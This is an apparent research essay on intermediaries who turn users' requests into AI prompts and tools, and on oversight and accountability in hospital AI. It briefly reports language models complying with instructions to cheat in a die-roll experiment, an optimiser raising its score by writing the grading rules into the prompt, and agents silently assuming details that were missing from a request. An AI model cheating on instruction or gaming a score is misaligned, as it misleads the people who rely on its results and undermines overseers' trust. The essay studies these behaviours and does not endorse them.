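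Rewriting works better when the software has information that the request lacks. In *Query Disambiguation via Answer-Free Context* (2026), a model rewrote difficult exam questions using background material that didn't contain the answers, and accuracy rose. The benefit disappeared when the model rewrote and answered in one step. The background material served the same purpose as an informaticist's knowledge of the ward, though somebody had to provide it.

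### Models that ask first

A questioning model can get new information from the user, as a human interviewer can. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define a question's value as

expected quality of the best result after the answer − expected quality of the best result now.

In the earlier example, the nurse's words pointed to the right tool 70% of the time. A question that always settled which tool she meant would raise that rate by 30 percentage points, but a question about the list's font would not raise it at all.

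The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, on this principle. They took detailed descriptions of photographs and hid up to 15 details from each. The model then questioned a simulated user that answered only what it was asked, and its reward was the share of hidden details that ended up in its final description. Training raised that share from 27.7% to 78.2%. When the model couldn't ask questions, it recovered about 14% with or without training, so it had learned to ask better questions rather than to guess better.

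The training also helped real people. In the main test, 76 participants described photographs they could see, then answered up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they liked.

| Average per image | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in similarity over an image from the participant's first description | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Time taken | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |

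These gains were calculated with a different similarity measure from the 2023 experiment's, so their sizes aren't comparable. The direction is still encouraging, because questioning improved on people's own words, whereas GPT-4's rewriting had made results worse. But the task was easier than the nurse's, since participants could look at the photograph whenever the model asked something, while she has to work out some of what she wants as she talks.

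Without special training, models have tended to ask too few clarifying questions. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most could usually recognise an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but when asked to answer ambiguous questions, even the models that sought clarification most often did so only about 5% of the time.

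More recent models still have this problem. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, removed details such as dates and technical terms from research requests, then gave them to two specialised research agents and to GPT-5.4 with search tools. The agents most often failed to notice that anything was missing. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and carried on. Their reports met the original need less well than reports written from the full requests, but the citations were just as sound. A lay reader could therefore receive a well-referenced answer to the wrong question. These results may not hold for GPT-6, which OpenAI has since released.

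Asking more questions doesn't always help. According to *LHAW* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked unnecessary questions in 38% of the trials in which it asked any, while Gemini models asked too little in 31% of theirs. *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that success on programming tasks often levelled off or fell as the number of questions grew.

In real use, Anthropic's programming assistant Claude Code stops to ask questions more often than people interrupt it, and it stops more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) attributes 13% of these stops to vague or incomplete requests and 35% to offering a choice of approaches. Anthropic warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

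An AI system that asks excellent questions can still learn only what the user is able to tell it. It can't watch the nurse at work, as an informaticist on the ward can.

### Optimisers need a score

An optimiser needs examples with known answers. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a typical procedure, using 100 to 300 examples. For the landlord's repairs chatbot, it would go like this:

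1. Staff mark which of 200 old messages were urgent.
2. The software runs a starting prompt on half of them and collects the mistakes.
3. A language model reads the prompt and the mistakes, and proposes several revisions.
4. The software tests the revisions on the other half and keeps the best.
5. After a few rounds, it tests the winner on messages it hasn't used before.

Optimisers sometimes write much better prompts than people do. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) reports that models evaluating customer support agreed with human specialists more often on every task when given optimised prompts instead of hand-written ones. On one task, accuracy rose from 58% to 73%. But in *Measuring Social Integration Through Participation* (2026), people had already refined the instructions through repeated annotation, and only 7 of 20 optimised prompts improved on them,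 by small amounts.

Rewriting prompts may do little to improve the results of strong models. Yang and Li (2026), in *Compile as Hypothesis*, tried four types of prompt optimiser on Qwen3.8-Flash, a model that reasons before answering, and found no significant gain. A hand-written prompt was also no better than a bare one. In financial analysis, for example, they scored 0.669 and 0.667. Yang and Li argue that a better prompt can fix a misunderstood format or instruction but can't supply knowledge the model lacks. Each main test used only 20 final examples, so the study could have missed small benefits.

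On GPT-6, one optimiser raised the financial score by 0.14. About a quarter of that gain came from the optimiser working out the scoring rules from its failures and writing them into the prompt, which didn't improve the analysis itself.

Somebody has to choose the score, and that choice is another translation of what the user wants. Take the landlord's two thresholds again. If the score is the share of the 1,000 monthly messages sorted correctly, the results are:

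| Chatbot | Emergencies missed | Routine messages passed on | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | 2 | 190 | 80.8% |
| Higher threshold | 10 | 30 | 96.0% |
| Never passes anything on | 40 | 0 | 96.0% |

An optimiser using this score would see no difference between the higher threshold and a chatbot that ignores every emergency. Suppose instead that each missed emergency counts as much as w false alarms. The lower threshold then wins when

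2w + 190 < 10w + 30,

which means that w must be more than 20. No optimiser can work out whether a missed emergency is worth 20 false alarms. The repairs manager has to decide that, or someone will decide it for her by picking a standard measure from a menu.

A system can also score well while behaving strangely. In *LLM-Assisted Stance Detection in Scientific Discourse* (2026), a prompt scored 0.81 while giving 99% of records the middle value of a band, so the model was barely using the scale. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Mitra and Mahmud, 2026) found that 17 answers could switch between right and wrong while the total number correct changed by only one. For the landlord, that could mean 17 tenants are treated differently.

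Many teams have no suitable score. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed people responsible for 86 AI agents in use or on trial, and interviewed 20 teams. People wrote the prompts in 79% of cases, sometimes with a model's help, and optimisers wrote them in 9%. Three-quarters of teams used no formal benchmarks. Optimisers may have become more common since then.

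### A few hours of expert time

The most promising results come from using software to decide what to ask people. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) worked with two education experts who were writing instructions for models to label what tutors do in lessons. The models were 53.4% accurate with the experts' early draft and 57.8% accurate with their final version, after six months of weekly meetings.

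He and colleagues also had six models apply the early draft and picked out cases on which the models disagreed. Each expert labelled 60 of these and explained why, which took just under three hours. A language model then revised the draft using their answers, and accuracy rose to 64.9%. Two optimisers that worked without expert labels did worse than the unrevised draft.

The experiment suggests that experts' time goes further when they judge difficult cases and leave the wording to a model. It doesn't show that three hours can replace six months, because these were the same experts, and they had probably learned in those meetings much of what they explained so quickly. A newcomer might contribute far less.

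### How the two kinds of intermediary compare

| | Human intermediary | Software intermediary |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the setting | Can watch people work and talk to their colleagues | Has only what people type or what records contain |
| Consistency | Two people may build different tools from one request | Treats similar requests more alike, until an update changes it |
| Cost | Skilled time for every new tool | Little per use, but people must supply examples and a score |
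| Errors across many users | Vary from person to person | Can be the same for everyone |
| Visibility of changes | May exist only in a conversation | Easy to record and show, but also easy to hide |

Running an optimiser is cheap. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) puts the cost of 141 runs and their evaluations at about $800, or less than $6 a run. But the landlord would also have to pay staff to label messages, whereas chess puzzles come with known answers. An optimised prompt may also need replacing if the task or model changes, because such prompts often fail to carry over, according to *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026).

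Shared errors matter most when many organisations use the same software. Suppose 100 hospitals request the nurse's tool, and each translation has a 10% chance of leaving out patients whose husbands are too frail to help. If 100 informaticists work independently, about ten hospitals get a faulty tool, and someone comparing hospitals might notice. If one shared rewriter makes a single choice for all of them, there is a 90% chance that no hospital has the fault and a 10% chance that they all do. The average number of faulty tools is the same, but when every hospital has the fault, comparing their lists doesn't reveal it.

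Asking the model to play several reviewers probably won't solve this. In a preliminary test, He and colleagues found that agreement between labels depended more on which model produced them than on which expert it was imitating. Human errors aren't fully independent either, since informaticists take the same courses and copy the same vendor's defaults.

Software could easily show the nurse what it did to her request. *Trustworthy LLM-Mediated Communication* (Rafi, Krishnamurthy and Balu, 2025) proposes a system that interviews people and lets them correct its summary before anyone uses it. The image-copying participants had no chance to make such corrections. Yang and Li found a less obvious change. During outages, a commercial service silently sent their requests to a different model.

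### Will the human role last?

Demand for deployment engineers has risen sharply, while the job title "prompt engineer" has become less common. The demand for deployment engineers may be temporary, because organisations need help installing their first AI systems and may need much less once models understand ordinary requests. The results on strong models partly support this, since skilled wording seems to do little to improve their output.

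For many coding tasks, too, people apparently no longer need a programmer to turn their wishes into code. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Among sessions that produced code, people in software jobs achieved a verified success in 34%, and people in other jobs in 29%.

The same data also support the view that the need will last. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, though only 20% of those about how to do it. Novices at a task reached verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for people with at least intermediate knowledge. But a model judged expertise from the transcripts, partly by who corrected whom, so some people may have looked like novices because their sessions went badly. Claude Code's users also chose a technical tool, so they are a poor sample of lay people.

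But the expertise that mattered was knowledge of the task. Anthropic counts an accountant who has never programmed as an expert if she knows exactly which rules a script must enforce. By that standard, the nurse may be better placed to direct a model than an engineer who has never worked on a ward. This weakens the case for a separate translator, though the nurse would still need someone to give the tool access to patient records and keep it working.

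The hiring figures can't show whether the need for human intermediaries is permanent, because a rush of first installations would produce the same figures at this stage. A more useful figure would be how many intermediaries an organisation still needs three years after its first system goes live. Model companies' heavy spending on deployment staff suggests that they don't expect the work to disappear soon, but they would also spend heavily in a short race for customers.

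Writing prompts for other people will probably not last as a job, but someone will probably still have to decide what counts as a good result, perhaps the nurse as part of their own work. Even if a model writes the whole prompt, someone who knows the ward still has to go through last month's patients and mark who should have been on the list.

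## How intermediaries change oversight

Once the nurse's morning list is running, somebody has to notice when it goes wrong and put it right. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out what a person needs in order to do this. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that someone oversees a system effectively if and only if that person has:

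- causal power, the ability to establish a sufficient causal connection to whatever needs to change, such as the system or its effects
- epistemic access, meaning "sufficient knowledge of their decision situation"
- self-control, the ability to choose any course of action open to them and then follow through with it
- fitting intentions, which for an overseer means wanting to reduce risks while giving other people's interests proper weight.

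The word "sufficient" is deliberately vague. A worker beside a factory robot may need a stop button, but someone checking an AI's advice on university applications may only need to be able to disregard it and report faults to the supplier. Options that only look real don't count as causal power, such as a stop button that is broken or an intervention that the workplace ignores.

### Who holds what on the ward

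Suppose the nurse's tool leaves out patients whose husbands are at home but too frail to help. This is roughly what the people around it would have:

| | Nurse (end user) | Informaticist (intermediary) | Ward manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Can arrange help for a patient who isn't listed, but can't change the tool | Can change the instructions or switch the tool off | Can demand a change or stop the ward using the tool, but can't edit it |
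| Epistemic access | Meets the patients, but doesn't know what the model looks for | Knows the instructions and can see every list, but doesn't meet the patients | Knows what staff and reports say |
| Self-control | Limited on a busy shift | Good, if he has time set aside for checking | Limited, because the tool is one concern among many |
| Fitting intentions | Wants patients to be safe, and a list short enough to use | Wants the tool to work, and to look like good work | Wants patients to be safe, and beds to be free |

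Nobody in the table meets all four conditions for this fault. The nurse is most likely to notice it, the informaticist can correct it, and the manager can require him to. The nurse can still help a patient she happens to know about, but the tool will keep making the same omission on other wards.

Sterz and colleagues wrote their definition for one person, though they say it could be adapted for groups. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) assume that several people often share the job. They describe at least three layers of oversight: correcting single outputs as they appear, watching for patterns and redesigning the system, and enforcing rules and contracts. In their example of an AI that looks for bleeding in brain scans, a radiologist corrects one patient's report, a clinical safety officer reviews trends, and a clinical lead can suspend the tool for some kinds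 of patient.

The arrangement can work well when users tell a system's builders about problems that the users can't fix themselves. *Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement* (Rubins, McCoy and colleagues, 2022) describes an alert that asked doctors to assign each patient to a primary team. A user at a small community hospital complained that it was no help. The informatics team followed up and learned that the hospital was too small to have such teams, so the alert had been appearing for every patient. Hospital leaders supported a change, and the informatics team switched the alert off there.

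But every handover can fail. Suppose a nurse notices half the patients her tool wrongly leaves out and reports half of those, 80% of her reports reach the informaticist in a form he can use, and he fixes the fault in 80% of those cases. Each patient left out then has a 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 16% chance of leading to a repair, so the tool would miss about six patients, on average, before anyone fixed it. If she reported nine in ten of the cases she noticed, that would fall to three or four. These numbers are invented, and real chances aren't independent, since a nurse who overlooks the first such patient may overlook them all. Still, oversight can be poor even with an attentive nurse and a competent informaticist, because a repair depends on every step succeeding.

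### What an intermediary adds

An intermediary with technical skill can use one person's complaint to fix a system for everyone. Rubins and colleagues describe an alert warning that a heart-surgery patient had not received a beta blocker, a common heart drug. One user dismissed it with the comment that the patient had "already received beta blocker". The user could only have dismissed the alert again for the next patient, but the informatics team found that the alert's drug list left out carvedilol, which is a beta blocker. After the team added it, the alert appeared 97% less often.

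Intermediaries can also look for faults that nobody has reported. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a hospital's review of its alerts. One alert, meant to help nurses arrange assessments for suicidal patients, relied on diagnoses such as depression from the patient's long-term problem list instead of the reason for admission. A nurse who saw the alert once would probably have thought it odd but not reported it.

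Another benefit is that a person can refuse. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), 390 people wrote instructions for reporting die rolls, where higher reports earned more money. Other people and several language models then carried out the instructions. When told to cheat fully, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time. Human agents were much more likely to refuse and report honestly, although refusing cost them money. Newer models may refuse more often, and an informaticist who refuses a manager has more to lose than a participant in an experiment.

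Two earlier experiments in the same work suggest that intermediaries could also discourage dishonest requests by asking people to be specific. About 95% of people were honest when they reported their own die rolls. When they had to give a machine an explicit rule for each number, about 75% still asked for honest reports, but only about 15% did when they could turn a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". People seem readier to ask for something dishonest if they don't have to spell it out. A landlord who asks for "fewer emergencies" from a repairs chatbot hasn't had to spell it out, but would have to if an intermediary asked which emergencies to drop. If the intermediary instead guesses what the landlord wants and does it, the landlord still avoids saying it.

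Finally, an intermediary can stop the system. In the framework that Cao and colleagues propose for hospitals, front-line clinicians can interrupt an AI agent and go back to working by hand, while informaticists and clinical leaders control which version runs. Where a vendor's software doesn't let a hospital restore an earlier version, the framework calls for pausing or disabling the agent until someone repairs it. A hospital can do that only if staff still know how to do the work without the agent.

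### Complaints that don't arrive

The intermediary who receives complaints also decides what they mean. If the nurse says the list is "missing people", the informaticist may interpret this as a fault in the tool, a request for a new feature or a misunderstanding. Only a fault is likely to reach the ward manager as a problem. He may also fix individual names by hand, which helps those patients but hides how often the tool fails. The Dutch intelligence officers went furthest, largely replacing their system's predictions while their managers continued to praise the system.

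Complaints can get lost without anyone meaning to suppress them. At Partners HealthCare, a hospital group in Boston, clinicians who dismissed an alert could type a reason. According to Healthcare IT News' *How 'cranky comments' can help spot CDS alert errors*, a student researcher reading these reasons noticed by chance that some described faults, which led to the discovery of five malfunctions. *Cranky comments* (Aaron, McEvoy and Ray, 2019) followed this up and found that the number of comments on an alert didn't predict whether it was broken, but strongly negative comments did. The comments revealed malfunctions in 26% of all active rules, which *Cranky comments* calls a lower bound. Clinicians had been describing broken alerts in a box that seemed to be for feedback, but writing there did almost nothing to get the alerts repaired.

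A lack of user feedback is weak evidence that a tool works. Even when Rubins and colleagues put a feedback link on every alert, users at Mass General Brigham in Boston left about one written comment for every 10,000 alerts. At Vanderbilt in Nashville, the rate was one for every 43,000.

### Users who no longer know what to question

A nurse who never instructs the model gets little chance to learn where it fails. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched 12 people use an AI agent that browses the web. Participants gave it tasks without knowing whether it could do them, and expected that more time experimenting this way would teach them what it could do and where to concentrate their checks. On the ward, the informaticist does that experimenting while building the tool, so he learns where the model fails and the nurse doesn't.

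The nurse may then ask worse questions. If she doesn't know that the model reads only written notes, she has no reason to wonder about things nobody writes down. This is harder to correct when the tool usually works, because it is sensible to stop checking something reliable. Sterz and colleagues use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to let a system's output replace one's own search for information, and note that long stretches without bad consequences can make people careless.

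This argument is based on how people learn about a system, and doesn't establish how much skill users lose when an intermediary takes over. The loss may be small for a nurse who would never have written prompts, but it is probably larger for someone like a Citizens Advice adviser, who could have learned by trying different questions.

Part of the remedy is to show staff examples of the system's errors. Sterz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people get better at spotting errors if their training includes some. The informaticist will have found plenty during silent testing, and could show the ward the worst of them in half an hour. A vendor's engineer may be less willing to do so.

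### One person's mistake, judged by the same person

Rubins and colleagues also describe a mistake with an alert for patients who take a certain type of antidepressant and are due to have an anaesthetic. While a team was preparing a document about the alert, someone changed the rule to fire for every adult so that it would be easy to get a screenshot. The change went live by accident, and the alert appeared in 2,042 patient encounters in the four hours before the team fixed it. It normally appears in one or two a day.

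Unlike that mistake, which was obvious to everyone who saw it, an intermediary's misreading of a request is usually hard to notice, especially for the intermediary himself. He tests the tool against his own understanding of what the nurse wanted, so the test won't reveal that he misunderstood. He also has a reason to want the tool to pass. Sterz and colleagues discuss a similar role conflict, in which a manager who must hire the best candidates also has to check the hiring system for unfairness.

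Trials of clinical decision support give some idea of how much it matters who evaluates a system. *Features of effective computerised clinical decision support systems* (Roshanov, Fernandes and colleagues, 2013) analysed 162 randomised trials published up to January 2010. Trials run by a system's developers had 4.35 times the odds of showing a benefit compared with trials run by outsiders (95% confidence interval 1.66 to 11.44). If outsiders' trials found a benefit half the time, developers' trials would find one about 81% of the time, with a plausible range from 62% to 92%.

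Developers may have reported better results because they were less willing to publish bad ones. But they also know best how to fit their system into a clinic, so their systems may really have worked better when they were involved. *Computerized clinical decision support systems for drug prescribing and management*, however, found no significant difference between developers and outsiders, although incomplete data limited that analysis.

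For newer AI models, the comparison is sometimes impossible. *Artificial intelligence in the risk prediction models of cardiovascular disease* reviewed 380 newly developed models. Their own developers had tested 103 of them on outside data, but nobody else had tested any. A hospital choosing among these models would have no independent result to consult.

### Recent experiments on human oversight

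Studies from 2025 and 2026 give mixed results on whether people correct an AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reports an experiment in which HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. They were as likely to follow an AI that wasn't designed to be fair as one that was. In interviews and workshops, professionals often put their company's interests ahead of fairness and lacked clear guidance on when to override the AI. The problem was at least partly their intentions, which a better explanation of the AI's output would not have changed.

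*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) reports more encouraging results. It scored how fairly recruiters treated men and women when viewing, clicking on and contacting candidates, with higher scores being fairer. The AI's recommendations alone scored at most 0.699. Recruiters choosing from those recommendations scored 0.791, and recruiters who skipped them and searched for themselves scored 0.813. Results were fairest when recruiters searched after looking at the AI's recommendations.

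The two studies measured different things, so they don't directly contradict each other. One possible reason for the better result is that the recruiters could search for people the AI had not suggested. If so, the nurse's tool should let her search for patients who aren't on the morning list, which would give her more power and knowledge.

Lack of choice also seems to affect how overseers see their own position. In an experiment with a simulated drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt they knew less and had less to do with the outcome than those who had one. A nurse who can't get the tool changed might stop regarding its faults as her concern. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops, suggests that stimulating work and real autonomy help overseers stay attentive and motivated.

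None of these studies compared the same users and the same AI with and without an intermediary, so we can't say whether intermediaries improve oversight overall. The wider research on overseeing AI is also limited. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) says that most of it is either conceptual or relies on controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks, and that researchers have only begun to look at what people do in real settings.

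### Writing down the choices and confirming them

The measures that might bring together the nurse's knowledge, the informaticist's access and the manager's authority are mostly ordinary office practices. The simplest is for the informaticist to keep a written record of his interpretive choices. One entry might read, "Patients with a partner at home are left out. I assumed the partner can help. I have not yet checked this with the ward." The nurse could spot the problem in a few seconds, but might never infer it from the morning lists. The record also helps whoever takes over when the informaticist leaves. Keeping it takes him perhaps an hour or two per tool. However, he can record only the choices he knows he made.

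The nearest evidence comes from Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, who studied assumptions made by a browsing agent rather than a human intermediary. In one task, the agent compared the cost of annual aquarium passes with daily tickets for a family. Only two of the 12 participants noticed that it had assumed the family didn't live in Washington State, which affected the price. In a second study, 12 people, eight of whom had taken part in the first, judged whether the agent's answers were right. They correctly rejected 65% of the wrong answers when they saw a list of requirements and assumptions, but only 39% when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, partly because a sensible-looking process reassured them. The two summaries covered different tasks, which may explain some of the gap.

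A third study tested a new interface built around such a list. Participants found errors faster, by about 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. The study again had only 12 participants, and those in the first two studies worked for a large technology firm, so lay users might do better or worse. Still, the result suggests that having a record isn't enough to make it a safeguard.

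A restatement goes further, because the informaticist can't continue until the nurse has confirmed his version of her request. This catches misunderstandings while they are easy to fix. But it takes her time, and she may sign whatever he gives her, much as she might say yes to a leading question. The false confidence in the third study could then cause harm, because he would have her signature as proof that he had understood.

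Restating the request through cases should make it harder to agree without thinking. "The list will leave out Mrs Khan, because her husband is at home" is easier to object to than "patients living alone". The nurse should confirm the restatement again after seeing some results. Several of the people using the browsing agent changed what they wanted once they had seen part of its work, which a signature collected beforehand could not have covered.

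### Tests and second builds

Acceptance tests let users decide in advance what the tool must get right, and they record this in a form that an intermediary can use but can't reinterpret. The nurse could mark which of last month's patients should have been on the list, and the informaticist could launch the tool only if it found enough of them. She would withhold some of her answers so that he couldn't fit the tool to them.

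The number of cases matters. Suppose the tool misses one in ten of the patients who should be listed, at random. The chance that a test with n such patients includes at least one it misses is

1 − 0.9ⁿ.

That is 41% with five patients, 88% with 20 and 96% with 30. The patients should come from real records, because a nurse who makes up examples will tend to think of the patients she already described in the interview. The main demand is on her time, perhaps a few hours, judging by the education experts who labelled cases for He and colleagues. The developers' trials are indirect evidence for having someone other than the builder set the standard, but they don't show how much user-written tests improve a tool.

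A second independent build exposes choices that the first builder didn't notice making. Another informaticist writes instructions from the nurse's original request without seeing the first set. Both versions then run on the same 200 patients, and the nurse looks only at the patients on whom they disagree. If each builder has a 10% chance of forgetting about frail husbands, and they forget independently, the second will remember in 90% of the cases where the first forgets, and the comparison can reveal the omission.

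Real builders will share more mistakes than that. The legal coders who encoded the same sections differently show that disagreements are common enough to look for, but not that comparing builds improves the tools. He and colleagues come closer to showing this, since their experts improved the instructions by judging cases on which models disagreed. A second build used to mean paying for nearly all the programming twice. With a language model, it may take a colleague an afternoon, although the nurse still has to settle the disagreements. A second build is hard to justify for a tool that drafts meeting notes, but easier to justify for one that decides which patients someone checks on.

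### Versions and complaints

Keeping versions of a prompt means saving every change with its date, author and reason. If the nurse says the list got worse in March, the informaticist can see what changed in March and restore the earlier wording. Storage costs almost nothing, but people have to use the system every time, even for a quick fix. When the lead-test alert in Boston changed, no log entry explained the change, and the team had to restore old backup tapes to find out what the rule used to say.

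Both hospital systems that Rubins and colleagues describe also send their informatics staff a daily automatic email listing every change to the alerts. This is worth copying, because people mostly won't check a record that they have to remember to open. But if the vendor updates the model, the prompt's version history will show no change, so the hospital also has to record which model was running.

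The last measure is a complaint route that bypasses the intermediary, so that he isn't the only judge of complaints about his own work. The best evidence is for a slightly different route, which bypassed the IT help desk but still sent complaints to the department responsible for the alerts. When the antidepressant alert began firing for every adult, comments through the feedback links reached the informatics team within minutes of clinics opening, well before reports through the help desk did. The links recorded the alert and the patient automatically, so users didn't have to explain the context.

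A hospital could also send copies of these comments to the ward manager or a safety officer, but someone would have to read them. Users at Mass General Brigham typed several hundred reasons a day for dismissing alerts, and most of these reasons weren't complaints. Aaron and colleagues' finding about angry comments makes the reading more manageable, since software can put those comments first. Extra readers can also weaken oversight if each expects another to act. Gaube and colleagues found a risk of this when they mapped a hiring system with two official overseers. One named person should therefore have to answer each complaint.

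Users also can't report a missing alert through the feedback links, because the links appear only on alerts that were sent. The nurse's morning list would have the same problem if it had a feedback button only beside each name. It needs another button at the bottom for reporting a patient who should have been on the list.

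## Who answers when something goes wrong

Good oversight catches a fault before it hurts anyone. When oversight fails, the people harmed want an explanation, and several people could each truthfully say that part of the decision was someone else's.

Suppose a hospital buys a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. A committee asks for an alert that will find 60% of cases. The informaticist sets the alert to appear at 35, the threshold a neighbouring hospital uses, without testing it on his own hospital's past patients. Scores at his hospital run much lower than at the neighbour's, so he would have needed a threshold of 14. (The thresholds at two of the four health systems that tested Epic's updated model differed by this much.) One night a man's score reaches 22. No alert appears, nobody starts antibiotics until morning, and he dies.

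His family would have to show that the wrong threshold prevented an alert. Suppose a threshold of 35 misses 75 of every 100 sepsis cases, and a threshold of 14 would have missed 40 of those anyway. The mistake then accounts for 35 of the 75 missed cases, or 47%, so the family couldn't show from these totals alone that it probably mattered. They could show it from the hospital's log of scores, because his score of 22 was above 14 and below 35. They would also have to show that an alert would have saved him, which is harder because staff ignore many alerts and treatment sometimes fails.

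The family of a man whose score had peaked at 10 would have a different complaint. He would have gone without an alert even if the informaticist had made no mistake, because the committee had accepted that the system would miss four cases in ten.

| Who | What the family could ask | A truthful reply | What the reply leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse (user) | Why didn't you see that he was getting worse? | There was no alert, and I had eight other patients | Whether his pulse and temperature should have worried her anyway |
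| Informaticist (intermediary) | Why 35? | It works next door, and the committee approved it | He never tried it on local records |
| Hospital (deployer) | Who checked the number? | We rely on our informatics team | It gave the team no time to check, and didn't ask for proof |
| Company that built the model | Why does your software accept a threshold that misses most cases? | Our manual tells hospitals to test thresholds locally | The settings screen could have shown how many cases each threshold would miss |

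### Theories of dispersed responsibility

The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this difficulty the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He argued that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson preferred to judge each person separately, by asking whether they contributed to the outcome and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses them. He rejected the easy solutions of holding the person at the top responsible for everything or blaming the organisation as a whole.

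Thompson's test separates the people in the sepsis case quite well. The nurse didn't know the threshold and had no reasonable way to find out that it was wrong. The informaticist didn't know either, but he could have found out by running the model on last year's patients. His ignorance is a poor excuse unless the hospital gave him no time or no access to the records, in which case his managers share the blame.

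Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996) and identified three more barriers to accountability. People treat bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and companies claim ownership of software without accepting liability for it. She also argued for keeping accountability separate from compensation. For example, the hospital's insurer could pay the family without anyone explaining where the 35 came from.

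In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described how computers had changed the Dutch public bodies that handled student grants and traffic fines. Officials had once used their own judgement in individual cases. As software took over the cases, that discretion moved to its designers, whom the public never met and whom the usual checks on officials didn't cover. A sepsis alert threshold similarly moves discretion from the many nurses and doctors who decide when to worry to the one person who sets the threshold. The shift is only partial, because a nurse can still call a doctor without an alert.

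The people who gain this discretion don't always feel that they have it. For *Understanding Data Professionals in the Police* (2023), Fest, Schäfer and colleagues interviewed 21 people who build data systems for the Dutch police, the force whose intelligence officers had replaced the crime predictions. Most had no benchmark for deciding when a system was good enough to try out or launch. One was waiting for an accuracy dashboard to turn green, but when the researchers asked what counted as green, he conceded that data scientists more or less make such standards up. He also said that the people requesting a system often couldn't explain what they wanted, so "you give it your own interpretation". They generally agreed to whatever he suggested because they had no better idea.

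The builders cared about privacy and fairness, and nearly all of them knew the police's own quality framework for data projects, but they didn't use it regularly. None could recall asking a lawyer or privacy officer to check their reading of the rules before building it into a system. They also had reasons for thinking that responsibility lay elsewhere:

- 85% pointed to the complexity of the organisation. Managers made some of the decisions, colleagues reviewed the code, and a human would always have the last word.
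- 12 of the 21 said that their system was still an experiment.
- About half felt far removed from the citizens it might affect.
- Some put off questions about values until the system was closer to completion.

Fest and colleagues regard this distancing as a symptom of a new job whose duties nobody has defined, which seems fairer than calling it evasion. Their study covers only one police force, which builds many of its systems itself. But David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus found much the same when they interviewed 27 AI engineers from industry, universities and open-source projects for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"* (2023). The engineers, who built systems from parts other people had made, often thought that preventing harm was a job for whoever came before or after them in the supply chain. If everyone in the sepsis case reasoned like this, the company would leave the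 threshold to the hospital, the informaticist would leave mistakes to the nurse, and the nurse would assume that somebody had tested the alert.

Madeleine Clare Elish, who also studied the Sepsis Watch nurses, argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when responsibility is this spread out, the nearest human operator can take the blame for a failure. This protects the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by taking the force of a crash. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447. In both cases, public accounts focused on operators who had limited control over what the automated systems were doing. Case histories like these can't show how often operators are blamed in this way.

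In the sepsis case, the nurse was the person closest to the patient, so an inquiry could easily focus only on her. An intermediary gives the hospital a second person to blame. The informaticist chose the number, and his name is probably beside it in the system, whereas the only record of the committee's part may be the word "approved" in some minutes. He deserves some of the blame, but he could also end up with the committee's and the company's shares.

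Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, argues that responsibility lies towards the user's end of the chain. He starts from Promise Theory, in which independent agents can make promises only about their own behaviour. Whoever receives an output is free to refuse it and is therefore responsible for accepting it. A company that builds a tool on a language model is responsible for acting on the model's replies, and the end user has the final responsibility for using the service.

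This works for the informaticist, who could have refused his neighbour's number, but it works badly for the nurse, who received no output to accept or refuse and probably had no say in whether the hospital used the model. Burgess allows that negligence elsewhere in the chain can shift the balance of blame. In hospitals that exception would have to cover many cases, because patients and most staff can't choose another system.

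### When a named intermediary makes accountability easier

An intermediary probably makes failures easier to explain. If the nurse had typed her own instructions into a chatbot, the hospital might never have learned what she asked for. An informaticist who kept the kind of record described in the previous section could show the family in an afternoon that he chose 35 on a certain date, copied it from next door and didn't test it.

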